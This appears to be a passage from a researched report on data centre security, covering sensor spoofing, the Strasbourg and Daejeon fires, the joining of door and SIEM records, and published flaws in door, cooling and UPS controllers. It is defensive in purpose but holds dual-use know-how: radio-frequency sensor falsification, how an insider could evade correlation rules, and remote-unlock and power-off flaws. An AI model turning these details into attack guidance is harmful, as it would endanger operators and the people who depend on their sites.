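Sensor readings can stop arriving without the operator noticing. When a controller loses its connection, some screens keep displaying the last value, so an outdated 24 °C looks the same as a current one. Some controllers send a reading only when it changes by a set amount, so a lack of new readings may mean a stable temperature or a dead link. Operators can reduce the problem by timestamping every reading, marking old ones as stale and requiring a regular signal from each controller.

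Wang and colleagues list noise, faults and sparse coverage among the weaknesses of data centre sensors. They also say the usual practice of having staff watch DCIM and decide what to do is labour-intensive and error-prone.

### Deliberately false readings

Someone can also make a sensor give false readings by interfering with it from a distance. The best-known demonstration is *Trick or Heat?* (2019), by Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues. Radio waves that reach a temperature sensor's wiring normally average out to zero, but at some frequencies the amplifier turns them into a steady offset, which the controller registers as a change in temperature.

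The researchers tested the effect on equipment including an incubator for newborn babies. They could make its control system heat or cool the incubator without touching it or setting off its temperature alarms. Common defences were not enough to prevent this, so they designed a low-cost detector for the interference itself.

The result does not transfer directly to data centres. An attacker would need to get a strong enough signal to the right sensor, and distance, metal cabinets and shielded cables make that harder. The danger is greatest where one sensor controls a pump or chiller for many racks. A falsely high reading could trigger a needless shutdown, and a falsely low one could let equipment run hot.

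The chips' own sensors can still switch off a server when the room sensor is wrong. Operators can also detect a false reading by comparing physically related readings. The heat that coolant carries away equals its mass flow times its heat capacity times its rise in temperature. In a 120-kilowatt rack, water flowing at 2.87 kg per second should warm by 10 °C. If interference lowers the outlet reading by 3 °C, the calculation gives 84 kilowatts while the power meter still shows 120. An intruder inside the BMS could falsify both the temperature and the flow, so the power reading should come from a separate system.

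Wang and colleagues work on a more elaborate version of this comparison, a digital twin, which is a computer model that predicts a data centre's next state from its current one. When they tested their method on a cooling coil, it predicted more accurately than a physics model built by a human expert. Their aim was better design and lower energy use rather than security, but a gap between a prediction and a sensor's reading could also show that the reading is false. One obstacle they note is that a stable data centre produces few examples of abnormal conditions, and creating them on purpose is expensive and risky.

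### Strasbourg, March 2021

The OVHcloud fire began on the ground floor of a six-level building, in two rooms that held a UPS and its lead-acid batteries, according to *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, France's industrial accident investigation bureau.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:15 | A sensor behind the UPS gives an odd humidity reading |
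| After 00:30 | Humidity there rises again, more sharply |
| 00:35 | The fire alarm sounds; cameras show fire in the UPS and in the battery room |
| 00:37 | A guard finds thick black smoke |
| About 00:50 | Smoke detectors have gone off on every floor |
| 00:59 | Firefighters arrive |
| 01:13 | OVH cuts the building's backup power |
| 01:40 | Temperature sensors two floors above the fire reach the top of their range |
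| 01:50 | The grid operator cuts the site's supply |
| About 02:30 | The site is electrically safe, by the investigators' estimate |

The detectors worked, and everyone got out. BEA-RI cautions that they detected smoke rather than flames, so the alarms on the upper floors do not mean that the fire had reached those floors by 00:50. The alarms do show how easily air moved through the building, which OVH had designed to let outside air cool the servers.

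The failure was in the response. The site had no automatic extinguishing system and no easily accessible main switch. Staff had to disable the generators because they would start automatically when the mains failed, and the batteries could supply power for about another 20 minutes. Firefighters avoided using large amounts of water while the current was on. By the time the site was electrically safe, the whole building was on fire.

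The rise in humidity is the only possible early warning, and BEA-RI could not tell whether it came from a sensor error or from real moisture, perhaps a leak from the nearby cooling system. The sensors also recorded slight warming, but that cannot explain the rise because warming lowers relative humidity. Moisture could have caused a short circuit, as could the maintenance technicians did that morning on the same UPS, which kept switching into bypass mode for no known reason.

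Records of the UPS's voltage, current and operating mode might have established the cause, but OVH told the investigators that it did not have them. It did not monitor the batteries either. BEA-RI therefore left the cause undetermined in May 2022, while court-appointed experts continued their own examination.

The fire destroyed the building where it started and four of the 12 rooms in the one next door. At the worst point, about 464,000 domain names were unavailable. BEA-RI put the damage to the buildings alone in the millions of euros. In its reply to the investigators, OVH (2022) promised automatic extinguishing at every site that lacked it, and separate buildings for battery rooms where possible. BEA-RI had also called for monitoring of battery condition, but OVH answered only that it follows the manufacturer's recommendations.

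### Daejeon, September 2025

South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon kept lithium-ion batteries in the same room as its servers. According to the National AI Strategy Committee's *Directions for AI Government Infrastructure Governance and Innovation* (2026), workers were moving the batteries to the basement to separate them from the servers when a battery sparked. The fire burned out the fifth-floor room, and all 709 government systems at the centre stopped.

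The published findings rely more on a battery log, testimony and site inspections than on environmental readings. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police investigation reveals auxiliary power remained on during NIRS data center fire* (2025) gives the police account, in which workers reportedly switched off the main power at 7:09 p.m. and the fire broke out at 8:16 p.m. Witnesses said the auxiliary power connected to the batteries had stayed on.

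The battery's log showed a charge of about 90%, which experts corrected to about 80%. The error made no practical difference, because both figures are well above the limit in manufacturers' manuals, which call for a charge below 30% before anyone moves such a battery. Testimony was less reliable than the log. In the first days, workers and officials put the gap between the power cut and the sparks at about 40 minutes, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police probe lithium-ion batteries, conflicting accounts in Daejeon data center fire* (2025), but the times police later gave make it 67 minutes.

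*Work Without Cutting Power, Manual Left on a PC* (Kim, 2026), a report for the Korean news agency Newspim, summarises South Korea's audit board's own investigation, published in September 2026. Workers had switched off only one of the eight breakers on the battery racks and had not properly insulated the cables they disconnected. The board concluded that a spark from this work started the fire. The centre had a manual for battery fires, but it was stored on one employee's computer and nobody had distributed it.

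Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored* reported that the gas fire-suppression system went off, but it was ineffective. A lithium cell in thermal runaway heats itself and produces its own oxygen, so gas that smothers an ordinary fire does not stop it. BEA-RI recommends large amounts of water for such fires, because water also cools the cells. The Daejeon centre asked firefighters not to spray its equipment, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

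The fire disrupted temperature and humidity control, and officials suspended services to keep the servers from overheating, according to Sakshi Post's *South Korea*, a wire report from the day after the fire began. Many systems therefore went offline even though the flames had not reached them.

Full recovery took 95 days. Kim reports that 237 of the 690 backup facilities were in the same room as the original systems, and that some systems lost both copies. The centre had estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won (about $44 million). The Korea Times reports that the audit board's estimate, which included social costs, was 351.1 billion won (roughly $260 million at the same exchange rate).

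Physical security had also interfered with fire safety. In 2024 the centre refused to let fire authorities inspect its server rooms, including the one that later burned. An official said the rooms were a security zone. An operator can avoid that conflict by letting inspectors in under escort.

### What usually causes outages

Fires on this scale are rare, and an alarm is much more likely to mean a power fault. The Uptime Institute certifies data centres and surveys their operators. Its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that power problems caused 45% of operators' most recent impactful outages in 2025, down from 54% in 2024. Only 96 operators answered that question, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way and the fall may be due to chance.

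The most common cause depends on the kind of outage. When Uptime asked about IT services in general, it was network problems. Among outages that became public in 2025, it was damage to fibre and cables. For power-related outages, operators most often blamed UPS failures, followed by transfer switches and generators.

Safety equipment causes outages too. The share of outages that operators attributed to fire suppression rose by six percentage points in a year, and Donnellan and colleagues suggest that accidental activation is part of the reason. They consider early smoke detection with water sprinklers the most effective protection against battery fires, but warn that it may cause more precautionary outages. Major fires have gradually become more frequent. Lithium-ion batteries have clearly contributed, though rapid growth in the number of data centres may explain part of the rise.

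In the 2026 survey, 92% of respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages. Daejeon fits that pattern, since workers left breakers on and managers did not check who was doing the work. The surveys rely on operators' judgement of the cause, so sabotage that looked like a failed UPS would count as a power fault.

These figures are of little use for judging the largest AI sites, most of which opened too recently to be included. Donnellan and colleagues note that developers built some of them quickly, with relatively little backup and designs closer to those of cryptocurrency mines. More recent evidence suggests that designs are becoming sturdier, but how often and why these sites fail is not yet well understood.

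## How are door and sensor records joined to cyber monitoring?

A temperature alarm shows that something changed in a room, and a door record shows whose card opened the door. To find out whether the two are connected, an operator has to compare records from separate systems, which use different formats and often have different managers. Doing this by hand after an incident can take days. If the operator sets up the link between the records in advance, an alert can go out while the visitor is still in the building.

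*Situational Awareness For Electric Utilities* (McCarthy, Alexander and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail an installation that a cybersecurity centre at NIST built and tested with a working power plant. Energy companies had told the centre that they monitored their offices, control equipment and doors separately, and that staff lost time searching the logs to trace a fault.

### From separate records to one alert

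The operator first collects the records. The PACS supplies its door log, and cameras supply events, such as movement or a lost connection, with links to the footage. The BMS supplies alarms, settings changes and the account that made each change. Servers and network switches report logins, inserted devices, opened cases and cables that go live or dead. Repair orders, visitor bookings and shift rotas are just as important because they explain most odd events. A log collector program usually gathers all this on site first, so that nothing is lost if the link to the SOC fails.

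Door and server records can be matched by time only if their clocks agree. Servers usually correct their clocks against a time server on the network, but an older door controller may rely on its own quartz clock. An error of 20 parts per million, which is ordinary for quartz, adds up to about 1.7 seconds a day, or two and a half minutes after three months. Summer time can add an hour to the difference, so operators with several sites convert all timestamps to one standard time.

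Clock errors widen the time window the SIEM has to search. Suppose a rule checks whether anyone entered a hall in the ten minutes before a login there. If the door clock may be wrong by three minutes either way and the server clock by one, the SIEM has to accept door records from 14 minutes before the recorded login to four minutes after it. In a busy hall, this 18-minute window takes in more people who had nothing to do with the login.

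In the NIST installation, each device stamped a record with the time when sending it, and the collector stamped it again on arrival to reveal clock problems. If a gap that is normally two seconds jumps to five minutes, the network may have held the record back, or someone may have changed the device's clock. The door records did not get this check because the SIEM read them directly from the door software's database.

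Next, the operator has to match the people in the two sets of records. A door record contains a card number and a server record contains a user account, so the SIEM needs a table showing which card and which accounts belong to the same person. The table also needs dates, since a visitor badge may belong to an electrician on Monday and an auditor on Tuesday. Shared accounts prevent this matching, because if six technicians all log in as "admin", the server record could refer to any of them.

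American federal agencies avoid part of this problem by issuing one card for both doors and computers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, chairs the Interagency Security Committee, which sets security standards for civilian federal buildings. The committee's guidance, *Security Convergence* (2022), includes an example scheme in which buildings at the three lowest security levels require only the card, the fourth level adds a PIN, and the fifth adds a fingerprint or similar check. A single card makes it easy to match door and computer records, but a thief who has the card and its PIN can use them on both the door and the computer.

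Machines also have to be matched to their physical locations. A server's record identifies it by a serial number or network address, but a guard needs to know the hall, rack and shelf. The inventory in the DCIM software normally links the two. If a technician moves a server and nobody updates the inventory, the guard goes to the wrong rack. McCarthy and colleagues call an up-to-date inventory an absolute necessity, because without one it is extremely difficult to tell an unauthorised device from an authorised one.

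The records also have to share a format before a rule can compare them. "Access granted, reader 7" and "login success, host b14-06" both become entries with a time, place, person, action and result. This conversion can take considerable work. In the how-to volume of their guide, McCarthy and colleagues give instructions for building custom connectors for three of the products they used, including the door software.

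The SIEM can now apply correlation rules, the patterns that trigger its alerts. For the door test, the NIST team's rule put each door event on a temporary list with a time limit, and a dashboard showed the results alongside alerts from the control network.

Finally, the alert has to reach someone who can check the room. The analyst on duty may be in another city, so a useful alert includes the hall and rack, the badge holder's name, the nearest camera and the guards' phone number. In the guide's sample case, someone uses a badge to enter a substation, and a new device then appears on its network. The analyst attaches both alerts to one incident record, which comes with a response procedure and two tasks.

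### One technician's visit

Suppose a technician has an order to replace the network card in server 6 of rack B14. The visit leaves these records, with the times already corrected.

| Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 13:40 | Repair orders | Replace network card, server 6, rack B14 |
| 14:02 | PACS | Badge 40817 opens the door to hall 2 |
| 14:02 | Camera | One person enters hall 2 |
| 14:06 | Rack lock | Badge 40817 opens rack B14 |
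| 14:09 | Management controller | Server 6 shuts down |
| 14:10 | Power meter | Load on rack B14 falls |
| 14:11 | Management controller | Case of server 6 opens |
| 14:31 | Management controller | Case closes and server 6 restarts |
| 14:33 | Network switch | Unknown hardware address on the port for server 6 |
| 14:37 | Server 6 | Account belonging to the holder of badge 40817 logs in |
| 14:44 | PACS | Badge 40817 leaves hall 2 |

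Three of these records would look alarming on their own: a server went down, its case was opened, and an unknown device joined the network. The repair order accounts for all three. Every network card has its own hardware address, so a new card looks like a new device. The SIEM can confirm that the address belongs to the new card by checking it against the list of spare parts.

Clock correction matters even in this simple case. If the rack lock's clock runs five minutes slow, its original record shows the rack opening at 14:01, a minute before the technician entered the hall. Without correction, a rule that flags racks opening in an empty hall would raise a false alarm.

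Suppose a second unknown address appears at 14:22, on the management network, from a port in the next rack. The repair order doesn't cover that rack, and badge 40817 is the only one in the hall. Someone may have switched on a sensor there remotely, or the technician may have plugged something in. The technician will be in the hall for another 22 minutes, so a guard has time to look at the port and ask the technician about it. If the analyst doesn't see these records until the next morning, the device may have been in use all night.

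### Five rules and their innocent explanations

| What the SIEM looks for | What it could mean | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A login at a server's console with nobody badged into the hall | An intruder followed someone in | An administrator used the remote console, or a colleague held the door | Film of the hall entrance |
| A server case opened without a work order | Tampering, or theft of a drive | The technician opened the wrong server, or the order was late | Ask the technician and count the parts |
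| A new device on a switch port soon after a visit | A planted device | A replacement part with a new address | The spare parts list |
| A door held open while a network link drops | Someone is removing equipment | Staff are wheeling in a new rack and have unplugged the old one | The delivery booking, and a guard |
| An account logs in from another city while its owner's badge is on site | A stolen password or a borrowed card | The owner left without badging out | Telephone the owner |

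Most matches will be innocent, because repairs are much more common than intrusions. A rule is therefore useful only if someone can check its alerts quickly.

The rules on console logins and opened cases raise an alert when an expected record is missing, so they give false alarms when records fail to arrive. If the SIEM loses its connection to the PACS at noon, every console login that afternoon looks like an intruder's. The console rule also needs card readers at the exits, because without them the SIEM cannot determine when a hall is empty. The rule on new devices, by contrast, raises no alert if the door record is missing, because there is no visit to match.

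An operator therefore also needs an alert for missing records. The regular signals that reveal a failed temperature sensor work for door controllers too, but McCarthy and colleagues point out that the SIEM can detect missing signals only from devices that report to it directly. If a sensor reports through another system, that system has to check for them.

An insider who learns the rules can stay within them, for example by planting a device during a genuine repair in the right rack. One who can also write repair orders can create the excuse in advance. Operators can make this harder by having one person approve the order and another carry it out, and by comparing the parts taken from the store with the parts in the machine.

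### What the NIST test showed

NIST's installation was split between the University of Maryland's cogeneration plant and a NIST laboratory that stood in for a utility's head office. Twelve companies supplied products, which NIST accepted in the order the companies applied.

At the plant, taps copied traffic from the control network to two monitoring programs. One kept an inventory of the network's devices, and the other looked for suspicious traffic. A database collected readings from the plant's control system, and a door controller reported when a door opened or closed. At the laboratory, a SIEM combined these records with alerts from two more programs, which looked for unusual plant readings and for attacks on the database.

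The team took care that monitoring didn't open a new route into the plant. Data left the control network through a one-way gateway, whose hardware can send but not receive. Before an engineer could reach the monitoring software from outside, an operator at the plant had to turn a physical key, and the connection closed automatically after a set time, such as 30 minutes. The door sensor sent its data over a different network, which had an internet connection, so the team added a firewall that let only valid door messages through.

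The team then ran six tests.

| Test | What the team did | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door and equipment | Opened a door, then unplugged a cable to imitate a device going offline | The SIEM showed both alerts and the time between them | Pass |
| Malicious database query | Sent normal and hostile queries through an office application | Normal queries worked; the software blocked the hostile ones and alerted the SIEM | Pass |
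| Unauthorised access | Tried valid and invalid logins, then connected a laptop to a switch | Valid logins worked and the SIEM showed the failed ones | Pass |
| Unusual behaviour | Introduced new addresses, new protocols and heavier traffic, and tried to falsify plant readings | The SIEM showed the network changes; the team could not alter the readings with its set-up | Partial pass |
| Changed configuration | Injected a file to imitate unfamiliar traffic between devices | The SIEM showed an alert | Pass |
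| Unknown device | Connected a new device with an address in the normal range | The inventory program noticed it and the SIEM alerted an analyst | Pass |

These results are weaker evidence for joined monitoring than five passes out of six suggest. Only the first test used a door. The team expected the SIEM to correlate the timing of the two events and raise an alert, but the recorded result is that it displayed each alert and the interval between them, so a person still had to notice the connection. The sensor registered only that the door had opened, although the test description refers to matching the entry to a badge. McCarthy and colleagues explain that the sensor was a placeholder and that a real deployment would probably add badge readers.

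Some of the other tests were marked as passed rather generously. In the test of unauthorised access, the team expected an alert about the laptop and a block on its traffic, but neither appears in the recorded results. The configuration test was meant to catch someone loading new settings onto a firewall or switch, but the team injected unfamiliar traffic instead. The results also include no rates of missed or false alarms, so they show that the products can work together but not how well they would cope with a year of ordinary traffic.

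Much of the design would suit a data centre. As with the plant's equipment, an operator wants readings from cooling and power controls but doesn't want monitoring software to be able to send them commands. A one-way gateway meets that need, and the key switch would suit cooling contractors who ask for remote access. However, the gateway prevents the SIEM from querying a sensor to see whether it still works, so McCarthy and colleagues propose that the collector on the plant side check the sensors and send out regular reports.

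The substation rules would carry over less well to a busy AI data hall. A substation has few visitors, so a device that fails just after someone enters deserves attention. In a data hall, the same coincidence means little unless it is checked against the repair orders.

Normal behaviour is also harder to define. One of the NIST products needed five to seven days to learn the plant's usual traffic before it could detect anything odd. A site that adds racks every week never has a stable pattern to learn, and if an intruder's device is already there during the learning period, the software treats it as normal. McCarthy and colleagues warn of a similar limit in the program that monitored plant readings, which could learn which readings were usual but not whether they were correct.

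It isn't clear whether any operator of an AI compute site has published a comparable test. Google has described how it joins physical and digital records in its data centres, but without test results.

### Why a door system counts as operational technology

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) lists physical access control systems as OT, alongside industrial controls and building automation. It defines OT as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment, or manage devices that do, and that detect or cause a direct change in it. A door controller fits because it reads a card and releases a lock. The Interagency Security Committee uses nearly the same definition and also includes door systems. Many firms still treat door systems as office equipment, partly because the management software runs on an ordinary server.

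Whether door and sensor systems are classed as IT or OT affects how an operator can collect their records. IT equipment typically lasts three to five years and OT 10 to 15, so a new SIEM may have to read logs from an older controller than the SIEM's operators expect. Some OT has no encryption, error logging or password protection, and too little memory to add them. A vendor may also withdraw support if the customer installs third-party software. In these cases, it is safer to read the records from the door system's database or copy them from the network than to install a monitoring program on the controller.

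Updates are also harder. An IT team can restart a server overnight, but restarting a door controller may leave a door locked or unguarded, so staff have to plan the work and post someone at the door. According to the guide, any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. A rule that automatically locked the doors after an alert could trap people in a fire, so it would be unacceptable unless the exits still opened.

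### From the rack to the running machine

The "physical-to-logical space" (Google, 2024) runs from arm's length of a machine in a rack to the environment where the machine runs its programs. In some of its planning, Google assumes that the attacker is an insider already allowed on the data centre floor, so fences and doors no longer help. Three kinds of control cover this space.

The first approach is to limit what someone with physical access can use or tamper with. Google removes or disables exposed ports, uses firmware to lock the rest, encrypts stored data and monitors storage media for tampering. It also uses attestation, where the hardware supports it, to keep unauthorised devices out of service. Some racks have locked enclosures with alarms.

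A machine's management controller or operating system also sends an event when someone tries to log in, plugs in a device or sets off a tamper sensor. These events are useful only if the software sending them is genuine. Some machines therefore have a hardware root of trust, a component that lets the controller's firmware prove that it started up safely, which gives Google more confidence in the events.

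The third control acts on the reports automatically. Google combines the signals into a small set of high-risk events, such as an alarm from a secure rack door together with the opening of a machine's case. Programs on the affected machines can then stop sensitive services and wipe their data, the network can cut off the rack, and the work can move to other machines or another data centre.

In the NIST installation, a person had to read the screen and send someone, whereas this system can respond before a guard has left the desk. That speed matters most for model weights, and wiping one machine's copy does little harm if other copies exist.

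However, the response can itself cause an outage. Moving a website to other machines takes moments, but cutting off one rack could halt a whole training run. A saboteur might only have to open a door and a case to cause this. An AI operator could limit the damage by keeping spare racks ready and automatically wiping only machines that hold weights.

Repairs are another difficulty, because the system needs a way to suspend the response during an approved job, and an insider would try to obtain that approval. Google's description doesn't explain how it handles this. It states that an attacker who reaches a machine cannot extract any data or move to other machines, which is a strong claim from a company describing its own design as of May 2024.

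Google also has an advantage over many AI developers because it controls both the building and the machines in it. In a rented hall, the landlord usually holds the door records and the tenant holds the server records. A developer renting a hall would need a contract that gives it a live feed of door events for its own racks, and the landlord would have to agree to send a guard on request.

### Merging the teams

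Guards and network analysts usually have separate managers, budgets and training. The Interagency Security Committee argues that an organisation's overall security suffers when the two groups collaborate little or not at all. It describes three ways to bring them together, which an agency can combine.

An agency can set up a council that includes the heads of physical security, IT and cybersecurity, the insider-threat official, lawyers and others. It can put one office in charge, as NASA did in 2008 when it created a manager for a single agency-wide security strategy. Or it can leave its departments as they are and write an agreement about who does what, as the US immigration service did for its door systems in 2020. There, the IT office looks after the hardware, software and network access, while the security office tracks and audits who may enter.

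The immigration service's approach is probably the most practical for a data centre, where the guards often work for another company. The committee recommends that the agreement also set the level of service that the IT department owes the security department, such as how available the door system must be. It also suggests combining the two risk assessments that agencies carry out separately, so that staff list a building's computer systems, and the people responsible for them, before choosing its protection. The guidance is for federal civilian buildings and doesn't bind private operators. Its success stories also lack measurements. For example, the committee reports that NASA's strategy increased efficiency, but not by how much.

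In early 2019, the ASIS Foundation, the research arm of an association of security managers, surveyed more than 1,000 senior professionals. *The State of Security Convergence in the United States, Europe, and India* (2020) found that only 24% of their firms had combined physical security with cybersecurity. Counting business continuity, the planning that keeps a firm running through a disruption, 52% had merged at least two of the three functions. FMLink, a trade site for facilities managers, reported that 70% of those that had merged nothing had no plans to do so, or about a third of everyone surveyed. Respondents named differences in culture and skills as the biggest barrier to merging.

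A later ASIS survey suggests that merging security functions has become somewhat more common. According to ASIS International's *Convergence*, 29.3% of respondents had fully merged their security functions, 31.2% had done so partially and 39.5% had not. About 60% had merged them at least partially, compared with 52% in 2019. Most of the partial mergers joined physical security to business continuity, and fewer included cybersecurity. The 29.3% is not directly comparable with the earlier 24%, because the earlier figure covers two functions and the later one appears to cover all three.

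Both surveys rely on what security managers said about their own firms. ASIS International's *New ASIS Foundation Research Explores the State of Security Convergence* (2019) names AlertEnterprise, which sells security convergence software, as the sponsor of the 2019 study. The surveys also measure how firms organise their security staff. One firm can have a single security chief and still keep its door logs in a separate system, while another can send every door event to its SIEM even though its guards and analysts report to different people. The second firm is better placed to catch an intruder.

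### Objections to joining the records

A system that holds every record is a tempting target. An intruder who could read it would learn which halls are empty, when the guards patrol and which sensors are out of order, and one who could change it could delete the record of a visit. McCarthy and colleagues concede that the main strength of their design could become its vulnerability, and that altered or deleted records could be catastrophic. They add that keeping the records apart doesn't remove the risk, because the same information still exists in several places that each need protection.

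Their remedies are to let very few people log in, make stored records read-only and log everything administrators do. More than one person should have to approve any change to what a device reports, and a separate system should check that nobody has turned the reporting off. Digital seals can reveal altered records, but the NIST installation did not protect its records from end to end, because only the collector that applied a seal could verify it. The laboratory's collector could therefore show that nobody had changed a record after it arrived, but not that the record was intact when it left the plant.

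The risk is greater if the SIEM can also wipe machines and cut off racks, because an intruder who takes it over could do the same. An intruder in NIST's SIEM could have misled the analysts, but the one-way gateway would have kept the intruder out of the plant's controls. An operator who wants automatic responses could have each rack carry them out locally under fixed rules, so that taking over the central system isn't enough to shut down the site.

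The other main objection is privacy. Door records alone show when people arrive and leave. They show more when joined to logins and camera events, including how long someone spends away from a desk, whom they meet and perhaps how often they visit a prayer room or a first-aid room. Staff may resent being watched this closely, and resentful technicians may be less willing to report mistakes that the operator depends on them to report.

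The law also limits this monitoring. In the European Union, an employer must be able to show that monitoring is necessary and proportionate, and in Germany the works council has a say over equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which affects biometric door readers. A developer with sites in several countries may therefore be unable to use the same rules everywhere, so the Interagency Security Committee's suggestion of including lawyers in the governing council is sensible.

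Some privacy protections reduce security only slightly. The SIEM can show a code instead of a name until an analyst has a reason to look it up, and the operator can ban managers from using the records to judge attendance. Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Privacy rules favour deleting them early, but Google observes that organisations can take months or years to discover a breach. An operator that deletes door records after 90 days and finds a planted device after a year will have lost the list of people who visited the rack.

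## Can a hacker reach the locks, cameras and cooling?

Door controllers, cameras and the building management system (BMS) are networked computers, and they supply many of the records that a security information and event management (SIEM) system compares. An intruder who takes one over remotely may be able to open a door, watch a room or stop a pump, and to falsify the record that would have revealed the intrusion.

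### Why building systems are weak

Controllers for doors and cooling often stay in service for 10 to 15 years. Updating a UPS or BMS controller requires planned downtime, so owners often put it off, according to *State of CPS Security*, a 2026 report by Claroty, which sells security products for industrial and building equipment. Claroty found outdated firmware on 40% of BMS devices and 59% of power monitoring devices.

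Many of these devices also accept commands from anyone who can reach them. They use protocols such as Modbus and BACnet, which engineers designed decades ago for closed systems, without authentication or encryption. Claroty found that 88% of BMS devices used insecure protocols.

Outside service providers often manage a data centre's infrastructure, and their connections can lead to its core operations, according to NPSA's *Cyber security risks for users* (2023). Grant Geyer, a Claroty executive, argues in CyberScoop's *Why data centers now belong on the critical infrastructure list* that attackers often choose these routes because they can be easier to compromise than a well-defended perimeter.

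It is often unclear who should fix these weaknesses. Uptime Institute's *DCIM vulnerabilities escalate threat of cyberattacks* (2025) places DCIM software in a "grey space" between IT and facilities staff. CISA's *Mitigating Attacks Against Uninterruptible Power Supply Devices* warns that responsibility for a UPS may lie with IT, building operations, industrial maintenance or an outside contractor. A device may go unpatched because the IT team does not know it exists and the facilities team, which does, never sees the security notice.

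Operators are also combining these systems. S&P Global (2026) reports that large buyers now expect building, electrical and DCIM controls to converge. A combined system gives staff a fuller picture of the site, but it also lets an intruder who reaches it control more of the site.

### How many devices can a hacker reach?

Researchers can count exposed devices by sending a short message to many internet addresses and recording the replies. In 2021 the scanning company Censys found more than 750 power units of one model, Dataprobe's iBoot, according to *The Threat Lurking in Data Centers* by the security company Trellix. The scan missed units that owners manage through a cloud service from behind a firewall, so Trellix thinks the true number was much higher. A 2026 scan found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds, according to the Associated Press article *Iran built a vast camera network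 to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026). Most of those cameras probably watch shops, homes and streets, and such a scan rarely shows what kind of building a device is in.

Claroty instead counted from inside, analysing more than 750,000 devices at large data centres to see which ones communicate with the internet, directly or through one other machine.

| Equipment | Devices | Directly exposed | One hop away |
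|---|---|---|---|
| All data centre infrastructure | 174,577 | 993 (0.6%) | 32,157 (18%) |
| BMS | 39,335 | 266 (0.7%) | 5,410 (14%) |
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 5,833 (19%) |
| Rack power units | 6,486 | 14 (0.2%) | 2,668 (41%) |
| Cooling and ventilation | 3,695 | 1 | 1,204 (33%) |

A device is one hop away if it communicates with a machine that makes risky connections to the internet. An intruder who took over that machine could try to reach the device from there. Claroty doesn't report testing these routes, so the figures may include some that a firewall would block.

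Claroty's numbers have other problems too. It reports that 0.4% of all infrastructure is directly exposed, but its own counts give 0.6%. It counts 39,335 BMS devices in one place and 66,395 in another without explaining the difference. It also doesn't say how many sites it covered or how it chose them, and it sells the kind of product that it recommends. But the gap between the last two columns is so large that Claroty is probably still right that few building systems are directly exposed to the internet, and that a hacker would usually have to go through an office computer, a contractor's connection or some other machine first.

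### Flaws in doors, cooling and power

Once inside, the hacker has to take control of the equipment. Researchers have found ways to do this in most of the systems a data centre depends on, and suppliers have issued fixes.

| Published | Equipment | Type of flaw | Consequence | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | HID Mercury door controllers | Commands accepted without a login | Control of doors, alarms and logs | New firmware, web access switched off |
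| 2023 | CyberPower DCIM software and Dataprobe power units | Built-in passwords, ways around the login | Power cut to equipment, a route into the wider network | Updates, new passwords, no internet access |
| 2025 | Three DCIM products | Weak passwords, excessive privileges | Stolen accounts, altered data | Patches, a second proof of identity at login |
| 2025–2026 | Vertiv network cards for UPS units | A way around the login, remote code execution | UPS output switched off | New firmware |
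| 2026 | dormakaba door systems | Built-in passwords and encryption keys | Doors unlocked remotely | Updated software |
| 2026 | Trane cooling controllers | Missing login checks, remote code execution | Control of cooling and ventilation | Version 6.3 or later |

The door controllers matter most for the joined monitoring described in the previous section. In 2022 researchers at Trellix found eight flaws in them, six of which an attacker could use without logging in. The researchers showed that they could unlock any door and hide this from the monitoring system. The log from a compromised controller therefore cannot be trusted as evidence, but a camera on a separate network would still show who came in.

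Owners may not know that they have these controllers, because more than 20 companies sell door systems built on them. Trellix first linked the flaws to the wrong company, Carrier, according to a correction in The Record's *8 zero day vulnerabilities discovered in popular industrial control system from Carrier*. The product was on the US government's approved list, but Trellix warns buyers that such certification doesn't necessarily involve rigorous testing. CISA advised owners to update the firmware and noted that they could switch off web access to the controllers.

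The following year Trellix found four flaws in CyberPower's software and five in Dataprobe's power units. It saw no sign that anyone had used them maliciously, and both suppliers had released fixes by the time it published its findings.

Fixing door systems can take much longer. The consultancy SEC Consult found more than 20 flaws in products from dormakaba, a Swiss lock maker. In *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in dormakaba Kaba exos 9300*, Stockenreitner and Schober describe several ways an attacker could open any door. According to heise's *Access control systems*, SEC Consult reported the flaws in April 2024 and published them only in January 2026, after a year and a half of meetings with the company. Paganini (2026), in *Dormakaba flaws allow to access major organizations' doors*, reports that the flaws affected several thousand customers, some of them in high-security environments.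 He mentions energy firms, logistics companies and airports, but no data centres.

The Uptime Institute counted 27 published flaws in three DCIM products between December 2024 and August 2025. That is about three a month, roughly the same rate as in the previous 12 months, when there were 38, although the institute calls the change a significant increase. Among the 20 DCIM suppliers it had assessed, it found published flaws for only three products in two years, and it doubts that the other suppliers had found none. A buyer who avoids products with published flaws might therefore end up with a supplier that does not disclose them.

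The Vertiv and Trane findings come from Claroty's research team. CISA rates one of the Vertiv flaws at 9.3 out of 10 for severity. According to Facilities Dive, the team warned that an attacker could order a UPS to switch off everything it powers, which might affect an entire data centre. At most large sites, cutting power to the whole data centre would take more than one command, because servers usually draw power from two separate supplies. But if both supplies use the same model of network card, an intruder who can control one UPS can probably control the other. Claroty also says that backup equipment in general may have the same flaws as the equipment it backs up.

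### Stolen logins at two Asian operators

A hacker with a customer's password can get into the door system without exploiting a flaw in it. In September 2021 the security company Resecurity warned two data centre operators, one in China and one in Singapore, that someone was targeting them and their customers. Resecurity's *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations* doesn't name the operators, but Bloomberg identified them in 2023 as GDS and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres.

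The hackers probably got into the Chinese operator through a helpdesk system connected to other software. They took login details for the operator's IT staff and customers. Resecurity estimates, with moderate confidence, that the hackers collected more than 2,000 records, including email addresses, phone numbers and identity card references that the operator probably used to verify customers. They also obtained a list of the site's security cameras with their video stream identifiers, and took over an email account that staff used to register visitors.

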